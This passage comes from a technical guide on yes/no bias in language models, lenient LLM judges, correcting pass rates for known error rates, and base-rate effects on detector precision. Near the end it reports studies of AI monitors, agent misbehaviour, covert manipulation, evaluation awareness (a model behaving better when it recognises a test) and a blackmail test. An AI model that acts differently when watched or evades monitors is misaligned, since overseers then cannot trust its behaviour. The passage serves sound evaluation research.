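It also used only legal texts and one prompt for each wording. An earlier study by Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine older models for several biases known from surveys and found no consistent human-like pattern. Only 176 of its questions concerned acquiescence, and Braun objects that these used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which make it unclear what a "yes" means.

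*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open models from four families on yes-or-no questions. The correct answers were split equally between "yes" and "no", so a model that gave one answer more often was leaning towards it. Some questions asked about general facts, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Others asked about a short description, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao is making Yan's job easier.

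With no example questions in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the general facts, but three leaned towards "no" on the descriptions. Adding two worked examples reduced the lean in three families. Models trained to follow instructions leaned less, on average, than versions without that training.

Bhatt and Ivanova removed most of the lean by measuring the average gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" on 80% of the questions, then correcting for it on the rest. This works because half of the correct answers are "yes". If 90% of the correct answers were "yes", even an accurate model would show a gap, and removing it would make the model less accurate.

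### Newer models

Models still lean in different directions in 2026. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether one statement follows from another, for example whether "Savir might be at the party" makes it probable that Savir will be there. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no".

Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right and its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5, and the best reached 0.675.

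The table shows accuracy for some of them. A plain question begins with words like "Is it true that", and a negated one with words like "Is it false that".

| Model | Plain, "yes" is right | Plain, "no" is right | Negated, "yes" is right | Negated, "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 37% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 25% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 49% | 64% |
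| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 24% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95% | 35% | 94% | 9% |

Opus 4.7 leans almost neither way on plain questions but strongly towards "no" on negated ones. Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, leans towards "yes" on plain questions. DeepSeek-R1 answers "yes" to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning wherever they could, and the models might do much better with it on.

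Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model answers "yes". Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 23.5% of the time when asked "Is it incorrect that" and 84.5% of the time when asked "Is it not correct that", although the right answers were the same. English speakers often use the second form to invite agreement, so some of this increase may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

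### Agreement with a user

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) used questions with no correct answer to measure agreement in 106 models. Each model helped a user choose between two options, such as the cat names Luna and Willow. Parikh asked about each option in a separate conversation, so a model that always preferred one of them would say "yes" exactly half the time. Parikh also compared two wordings, which would cancel out a fixed preference for the word "yes".

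The wording changed the results far more than any general habit of agreeing could explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna said "yes" at these rates:

| Wording | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Willow is the better choice, right?" | 20% |
| "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" | 66% |
| "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" | 96% |

Most other models followed part of this pattern. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" from 103 of the 106, and 105 agreed more when the user said "I've settled on" an option. Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while many newer ones agreed less.

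Parikh then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant which. Adding "right?" had raised agreement by 24 percentage points in Phi-4 and by 16 in Qwen2.5-72B. With letters, these increases fell to 6 and 0, so much of the older models' apparent agreement was a preference for the word "yes". The newer models' resistance remained in 48 of the 49 models that had clearly shown it, so it wasn't a preference for the word "no".

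Parikh criticises Braun's design for failing to separate these two habits, and also warns against relying on a single neutral question. Asking "Should I go with Willow?" instead of "Is Willow the better choice?" raised the average rate of "yes" from 48% to 71%. Against that higher baseline, 81 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?", compared with 35 against the lower one. The study can't separate disagreement from refusal, because some models answer "no" when declining to choose.

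### Judges that pass faulty work

Researchers can measure a judge's leniency more directly, because people can check which answers are faulty. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. Language models also wrote the feedback, and people had labelled the feedback from six of them. A positive here is a valid piece of feedback, so the true positive rate is the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts.

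Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but typically rejected under 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. For a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, 1,000 items would divide like this:

| | Judge says valid | Judge says invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Invalid | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 94.4% of the feedback, close to the 92.5% that is actually valid. Its accuracy is 0.91, slightly below the 0.925 it would get by calling everything valid. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.61 because it is poor at telling valid feedback from invalid. Most of its rejections are wrong, as 37 of the 56 items it rejects are valid.

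Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. With this mix of items, its accuracy would be 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.69. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore prefer another judge, which misses three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, also shows the problem. The judge in the table would have a kappa of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared kappa with raw agreement for 21 newer judges that choose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Part of that gap probably comes from leaving ties out of the raw score, and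 choosing between two answers doesn't test leniency. But raw agreement is still a common way to justify using a judge.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the share of answers it passes to the share that is valid. Let *v* be the true share of valid answers, *t* the judge's true positive rate and *s* its true negative rate. The judge passes a fraction *t* of the valid answers and 1 − *s* of the invalid ones, so the share it passes is

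*o* = *v* × *t* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *s*).

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*o* + *s* − 1) / (*t* + *s* − 1).

For the judge in the table, this is (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), or 0.194 / 0.21, which recovers the true share of 92.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

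The correction is very sensitive to error when the judge is weak. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by almost five. If the judge passed 95.4% of the answers instead of 94.4%, the estimate would rise from 92.5% to 97.3%. With 1,000 answers, chance alone could shift the pass rate by 1.4 points in either direction, and the estimate by nearly 7. If the judge passed more than 96%, the formula would give an impossible estimate above 100%. If it passed valid and invalid answers equally often, its verdicts would contain no information about validity, and the formula would divide by zero.

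Errors in the judge's estimated rates add more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *v*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* + *s* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of answers judged, *m*₀ the number of invalid answers that people have labelled, and *m*₁ the number of valid ones. Suppose people label 1,000 answers from the programming example, 75 of them invalid, and the judge then scores an unlimited number of others. The margin of error is still about 6.6 percentage points. Using the 1,000 human labels alone and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 1.6 points.

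The correction therefore makes sense mainly with a better judge, or when a researcher can reuse the labels to evaluate many new models. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal true positive and true negative rates needs both to be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the human labels alone. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

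### Why the correction needs faulty answers

Estimating *s* requires answers that are known to be invalid. A researcher with only valid examples might assume that the judge catches every fault. The formula would then give 0.944 / 0.96, or 98.4%, and the true rate of invalid answers would be nearly five times the rate this implies.

A few faulty answers aren't enough to estimate *s* precisely either. If the judge rejects 3 of 12, the best estimate of *s* is 25%, but the true value could plausibly be 10% or 40%. For the same observed pass rate, the corrected share of valid answers would be 74% if *s* were 10% and 96% if it were 40%.

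Invalid answers are rare in this example, so finding 100 of them would mean labelling about 1,300 answers at random. But researchers can collect extra invalid answers, because *t* and *s* don't depend on the mix of valid and invalid ones. Lee and colleagues point out that some other corrections lack this advantage. One subtracts the judge's pass rate from the human pass rate on the labelled answers, then adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on the new answers. If half of the labelled answers were invalid, humans would pass 50% of them and the judge 85.5%, a difference of −35.5 points. Adding that to the judge's 94.4% pass rate on the programming feedback would give an estimate of 58.9%.

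The extra faulty answers still have to resemble the ones the judge will grade later. If a researcher added obviously wrong feedback, the judge would reject more of it, and the estimate of *s* would be too high. Some models' mistakes may also be easier to spot than others', so *s* may differ between the models being judged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in a larger statistical model, which can let these rates differ between groups of answers.

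### Letting a minority of judges veto

Developers often combine several judges by majority vote. This doesn't help much when all the judges tend to accept. In the programming test, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it. The veto rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

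The veto would be far more effective if the judges made independent mistakes. If each judge independently had a 25% chance of rejecting an invalid item, at least four would reject it 48% of the time, and all 14 would miss it only 2% of the time. In fact, more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. The judges miss many of the same items, so adding more judges brings little new information.

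Jain and colleagues used the veto mainly to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote (14.8 before the researchers repaired verdicts in the wrong format). The veto's error is small partly because two kinds of mistake cancel out. In 1,000 items with 75 invalid ones, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly pass about 52, so it would overcount the valid items by about 10. If half of the items were invalid, the same error rates would lead it to pass 82% of them all. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

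Their most accurate method applied the error-rate equation to all the models together. Each of the 14 models wrote feedback and judged everyone's feedback, which gave 196 pass rates. From these, they estimated the share of each model's feedback that was valid and each judge's two accuracy rates. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points, because it is hard to distinguish judges that are all lenient from judges that are all accurate. With human labels for five models' feedback, the average largest error on the sixth labelled model fell to 1.2 points. Labelling five of the six sets took around 200 hours.

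### Strict and lenient judges in 2026

Newer judges often lean towards acceptance too. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku were stricter than the others, catching more failures but also rejecting more successes.

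These ratios depend partly on how many failures the test contains, so the share of failures accepted is a better measure of leniency.

The prompt can change the direction of a judge's mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared several prompts on the same items, and its published figures imply these numbers of errors in about 1,200 verdicts per row and prompt:

| Judge | Basic prompt: wrongly accepted | Basic prompt: wrongly rejected | Long prompt: wrongly accepted | Long prompt: wrongly rejected |
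|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 2 | 61 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 16 | 18 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 4 | 22 | 54 |

With the basic prompt, all of these judges erred mostly by accepting too much. With the long prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 erred mostly by rejecting too much, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still erred almost entirely by accepting too much. All of them were at least 93% accurate with both prompts, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the change.

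Some language models judge answers more strictly than people do. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judge accepted 62% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, while people accepted 72%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted only about 3% of those that people rejected. It often rejected answers that were accurate but lacked detail.

### Questions about a model's own state

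A lean towards "yes" can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. In several recent experiments, researchers add a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as bread, to a running model. They then ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought". If it answers "yes", it may have detected the pattern. But the pattern may also have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

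Negative examples can separate these explanations. In one kind, researchers ask the model the same question without injecting anything. In a second kind, they inject the concept but ask an unrelated question to which the answer is clearly "no". The second kind is needed because a model might reliably say "no" under normal conditions but say "yes" to everything after an injection.

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the second kind of control showed that the whole effect came from the injections shifting the models towards "yes" on all yes-or-no questions. But when *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1, the injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models and methods differed.

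An unrelated question may also be too easy a negative example. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found little sign of a general lean towards "yes" when it asked Qwen and Llama models blunt questions with obvious answers. It then asked questions closer to the original, such as whether *another* model had received an injected thought. For injections at many layers, the models said "yes" to this question as often as to the one about themselves, so they were probably responding to the form of the question. For injections at other layers, they still said "yes" more often to the question about themselves than to the closer controls.

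Here too, the rate of false alarms depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model given an explanation of how it might detect a concept injection reported one in 39.9% of cases with an injection and 0.8% of cases without. When it was given a poetic text instead, its probability of saying "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes such controls, which make its result much stronger. The researchers trained a small, permanent change to a model's activations on equal numbers of cases with and without an injected concept. On 100 new concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. A change that only made the model say "yes" more often would have raised the false alarm rate too. The contrast score used with deception probes guards against the same problem.

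### No single direction

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models lean towards "yes" or towards "no". The same model can lean in opposite directions when the subject or a few words of the question change. Leniency towards faulty work is the most consistent of the three habits and is common among current judges, but it isn't universal, since the judge of legal answers was strict.

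Borrowing a correction from another study is therefore risky. A researcher who assumed that the judge of legal answers was as lenient as judges typically were on programming feedback would adjust its pass rate downwards, when that rate was already 10 points too low. Researchers have to measure the judge's two error rates with the same prompt and the same kind of material as the evaluation, so someone has to find or make the faulty answers.

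## From test results to rare events in real use

Accurate error rates aren't enough to predict how many of a detector's alarms will be correct in real use, because that also depends on how common positives are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of positives and flags 1% of negatives. On a balanced test its precision is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%. An operator then runs it on a million real conversations, of which one in 1,000 is positive:

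| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Negative | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is now 950/10,940, or about 9%. The detector still flags 1% of negatives, but there are 999 negatives for every positive instead of one.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in a form that is easy to do by hand:

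odds that a flagged case is positive = (positives / negatives) × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The last ratio is 95 for this detector, so the odds that a flagged case is a true positive are 95 to 1 on the balanced test and 95 to 999 in real use. Catching every positive would raise precision in real use only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

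With a precision of 9%, the detector can still be useful for choosing which conversations a person reads. A person who reads all 10,940 flagged conversations will find 950 positives, while a random sample of that size would contain about 11. But automatically banning the user behind every flagged conversation would result in more than ten wrongful bans for each correct one.

### Base-rate neglect

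Many people would wrongly expect most of this detector's alarms to be correct, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, traces the research to experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. In one of them, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. The researchers told some participants that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same estimates, because they judged mainly by how well a sketch fitted their idea of an engineer.

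Another well-known problem concerns a hit-and-run accident involving a taxi, in a city where one company runs 85% of the taxis and a smaller one runs 15%. A witness, who identifies taxis correctly 80% of the time, says that the taxi belonged to the smaller company. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would correctly assign 12 to the smaller company and wrongly assign 17 to it, so the chance that the witness is right is 12/29, or 41%. According to *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1980 that around 10% of participants gave the correct answer and 36% ignored the base rate completely.

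People often neglect the base rate only partly. In that paper's experiment, participants gave it an average weight of 0.45, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means using it fully. Over half of the individual answers fell outside that range, so people were also making other mistakes.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage objected in 1995 that the format of these problems causes much of the difficulty. People do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a standard breast cancer screening example, in which 1% of women have cancer and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Few people can work out from these percentages that only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Counts make this much easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, along with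 99 of the 990 healthy women.

Part of the objection is that the experiments also test arithmetic, which people can get wrong even if they know that base rates matter. Experiments can avoid this problem by comparing people's decisions about a rare disease with their decisions about a common one, because participants don't have to calculate anything. The lesson for developers is to publish expected counts, such as "about 9 of every 100 alarms will be real", next to the error rates.

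### False alarms in computer security

Computer security researchers faced this problem with intrusion detectors, programs that search a system's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The prevalence of intrusion records is therefore 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect detection.

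Axelsson argued that staff would soon learn to ignore such a system. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, although nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

Twenty years later, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They judged the base-rate fallacy to be fully present in only 10% of the papers. They also surveyed the papers' 135 authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research. The two figures are compatible because the survey answers described the whole field and most of the authors didn't reply. More than half of the papers used unsuitable performance measures to some degree, which can hide the fallacy from readers.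 A later review of security research on language models, *Chasing Shadows* (2025), found that papers discussed only about 16% of the methodological pitfalls that probably affected them.

The numbers can be far more extreme outside security. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a search for text in a rare language among 100 billion web documents, 10,000 of which are in that language. A classifier with 99% precision and recall on balanced data might find 9,900 of those 10,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.01% of the other documents, it would add 10 million false positives, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the documents it collected would be in that language.

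### Do language models neglect base rates?

Language models now review alarms and label data, so it matters how they handle base rates. The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns older models. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at first solved a breast cancer screening problem correctly, while Google's Bard gave the base rate as its answer. The GPT models also gave the base rate in some tests. This error is the opposite of base-rate neglect because it ignores the test result.

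*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five medical cases. After a positive test result, the model's estimates were more accurate than the clinicians' in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. Some of the clinicians' errors began before the test, when their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5% and the correct figure was 0.2% to 0.3%. Models can also start with the wrong probability. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that they often fail to recall a relevant base rate unless the prompt states it.

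Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, report near-perfect reasoning by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model considered a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. It estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then revised that estimate after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what its revised answer should have been.

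This was a weak test of base-rate use. In at least 99% of trials, the models said exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who performs surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The models' answers also depended on the order of the questions. When Claude estimated the surgery rates first, it was 100% certain in all 210 trials. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%.

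Labelling is a different task from solving probability problems. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelled Bengali social media posts and missed, on average, 37 of the 46 that people considered hateful. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) combined the votes of six models on posts about homelessness. The combined votes overestimated the share of harmful generalisations by 4.3 percentage points and underestimated the share of factual claims by 20.7. When examples were added to the prompt, the first error rose to 6.8 points and the second fell to 7.1.

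A model that sees one post at a time has no information about how common hateful posts are, so these mistakes aren't evidence of base-rate neglect. The model's definition of a category may also differ from the human labellers'. Telling it that positives are rare would probably make it flag fewer posts, which would reduce false alarms but increase misses. An operator can calculate a detector's precision directly, without relying on the model.

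### Published rates and how uncertain they are

The calculation requires a prevalence, and companies rarely publish one. An exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional dependence:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
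| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the user percentages into numbers of people. Of roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

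OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of cases. It gives no error rates for its detectors. If a published rate is the share of messages that a detector flags, it needs the same correction as a judge's pass rate, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed cases.

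Suppose the measured rate is 0.01%, as for psychosis and mania, and the detector's recall is 80%. If it never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 0.0125%. If it wrongly flags 9 in every 100,000 harmless messages, the true rate is about 0.00125%, a tenth as high. If it wrongly flags 10, there may be no real cases. A test on 10,000 harmless messages couldn't distinguish these possibilities, since even the worst of these detectors would raise only one false alarm on average.

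Rates per user are even more sensitive to false alarms. If a user sends 50 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, it will wrongly flag about 0.05% of harmless users each week, assuming independent errors. Errors at that rate would account for most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may use a stricter rule for users or check its flags in other ways, so this isn't evidence that its figures are wrong. But without error rates, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 560,000 people were wrongly flagged.

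*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a general formula for the error. If the true rate is *θ*, recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, a measured rate is too high by a fraction of about

*f*/*θ* − (1 − *r* + *f*).

If the true rate *θ* and the false positive rate *f* are both 0.1% and the detector's recall *r* is 80%, the measured rate is about 80% too high. The 20% of cases the detector misses offset only a fifth of the false alarms. Researchers can correct for this only with a good estimate of *f*. The paper adds that false positives on its platform are mostly borderline material, so an inflated figure may still reflect something users dislike.

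Errors in labels can also make a good detector look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated a perfect diagnostic model and tested it against imperfect labels. When 10% of patients were ill, the labels were correct for every ill patient but wrong for 10% of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, 10 would be correctly labeled ill and 9 wrongly labeled ill. The perfect model flags only the 10 who are ill, so it appears to catch 53% of cases. Researchers who use a language model to label real traffic face the same problem whenever positives are rare.

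### Reweighting a balanced test

Anyone who has both error rates from a balanced test can calculate the precision at another prevalence *π*:

precision = true positive rate × *π* / (true positive rate × *π* + false positive rate × (1 − *π*)).

Prevalence is usually uncertain, so it makes sense to try several values. The table does this for a detector that catches 95% of positives.

| Prevalence | Precision, 0.1% false positive rate | Precision, 1% false positive rate | Precision, 5% false positive rate |
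|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) applied this method to language models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is covertly manipulative. The test covered ten kinds of manipulation, such as hidden advertising and false claims of expertise, and half of the replies were manipulative. One set of instructions told the judge which kind of manipulation to look for. Another asked only whether the reply was manipulative in any way, which is closer to a real audit. The table shows results for the general question, with precision calculated from each judge's average error rates.

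| Judge | Manipulative replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | F1, balanced test | Precision at 50% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 0.77 | 81% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 0.75 | 60% | 1.5% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 0.57 | 94% | 14% |

On the balanced test, o3 has the lowest F1 because it misses more than half of the manipulative replies. But if 1% of replies in real use are manipulative, o3's alarms are about nine times as likely to be correct as those of Claude Opus 4. Even so, 86% of o3's alarms would be false, so neither judge would be good enough alone. These models are no longer current, but a newer one, GPT-5.4, flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 27% of manipulative ones under the same instructions.

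Error rates depend on the instructions as much as on the model. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies when told which kind of manipulation to look for, 19% when asked the general question, and 29% when given definitions of all ten kinds. Reweighting is useful only if the error rates come from the setup that the operator plans to use.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict that an AI agent is about to do something unethical from the harmless-looking steps that come before it. The researchers recalculated precision for a prevalence of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests in public collections of chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that this share is only a rough substitute for how often agents misbehave. Gemma 3 27B caught 86% of the unethical plans, and its precision at 8% prevalence was 35%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the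 ethical plans. With the same error rates, its precision at a prevalence of 0.1% would be 0.6%.

GPT-5.4 caught 69% of the positives and had a precision of 100%. Since it raised no false alarms, the formula gives a precision of 100% at any prevalence. But the test may have had too few negatives to reveal a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, precision would be 92% at a prevalence of 8% and only 12% at 0.1%.

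### When the negatives differ

Reweighting changes the number of negatives but assumes they are the same kind as those in the test. Negatives in real use may be easier or harder to classify than the test negatives.

Suppose half of a test's negatives are hard and half are ordinary. The detector wrongly flags 1.9% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, an average of 1%. Reweighting the results to a prevalence of 0.1% gives an estimated precision of 9%. But if only 1% of real negatives are hard, the real false positive rate is about 0.12% and precision is about 45%, much better than the test suggested.

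Suppose the test contains only ordinary negatives, so the measured false positive rate is 0.1% and the predicted precision is 49%. In real use, 2% of harmless conversations are role-play, and the detector flags 30% of those. The real false positive rate is therefore 0.7%, and precision is 12%. Adjusting the prevalence in the formula could not have revealed this, because the test contained no role-play.

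Evaluators can correct for a test with the wrong mix of negatives by measuring the false positive rate separately for each kind, then averaging the rates, weighted by each kind's share of real traffic, as with the security questions in the guard model tests. This method cannot correct for a kind of negative that is missing from the test.

Positives in real use can also differ from those in the test. If attackers adapt and the detector in the opening example catches only half of the positives, its precision falls from 9% to 5%. More seriously, it misses 500 of the 1,000 positives instead of 50, which would be hard to notice from the number of alarms because that number would barely change.

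### What flags on real traffic can show

Operators can check the false positive rate on real traffic without labelling any of it. All false positives are flags, so if *π* is the share of positives,

false positive rate ≤ share of traffic flagged / (1 − *π*).

A detector's false positive rate is at most the share of all conversations it flags divided by the share that are harmless. When positives are rare, the divisor is close to 1, so a detector that flags 300 of 100,000 real conversations wrongly flags at most about 0.3% of harmless ones, apart from sampling error. This limit reflects the operator's actual mix of harmless conversations, including kinds that nobody thought to put in a test.

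An operator can also check a reweighted estimate against the share of traffic the detector flags. The detector in the opening example should flag about 1.1%. If it flags 3%, either positives are more common than the operator assumed or the real negatives are harder than those in the test. Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would show which. If 30 of 300 sampled conversations are positive, precision is 10% and the false positive rate is about 2.7%. Labelling this sample takes far less work than labelling 100,000 conversations, though the operator still needs known positives to measure recall.

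### Evaluation awareness in benchmarks and ordinary use

Anthropic used real traffic in this way to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, and it might not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a copy of Claude to turn another copy's activations into short written descriptions. They then looked for signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6:

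1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a conversation.
2. Generate a description of the activations at each token.
3. Have a language model decide whether each description shows awareness of a test or benchmark.
4. Count the conversation as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions does.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming. The rate was under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

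The 26% would be hard to interpret without the figure for real conversations, because any of the 50 descriptions of a conversation could raise a false alarm. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary descriptions, and its errors were independent, the method would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of ordinary conversations. It flagged under 1% of real conversations, so the false alarm rate on ordinary descriptions must be much lower than 3%, at most about 0.02% under the same assumption.

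But conversations on claude.ai cover many subjects, while a coding benchmark contains only programming tasks, so a closer comparison is a set of 50 internal conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The method flagged two of them (4%). Both were about designing evaluations, so the method may have detected that topic rather than a belief by Claude that it was being tested. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is well above this range, but the 16% on the destructive-action test is only just above it.

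Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as approximate background noise and note that 10 of their 16 evaluations exceed 5%, which is a low threshold given the uncertainty. They have better evidence from rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Signs of awareness became less common or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. For SWE-bench Verified, real requests to fix similar bugs in the same software would be an even closer control, because some of the descriptions mention the benchmark's task format by name.

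The researchers don't interpret the percentages as the share of tests that Claude recognises, and they call the rule of one description in 50 arbitrary. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the method found awareness of being tested less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long response.

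## Building and reporting a two-sided test set

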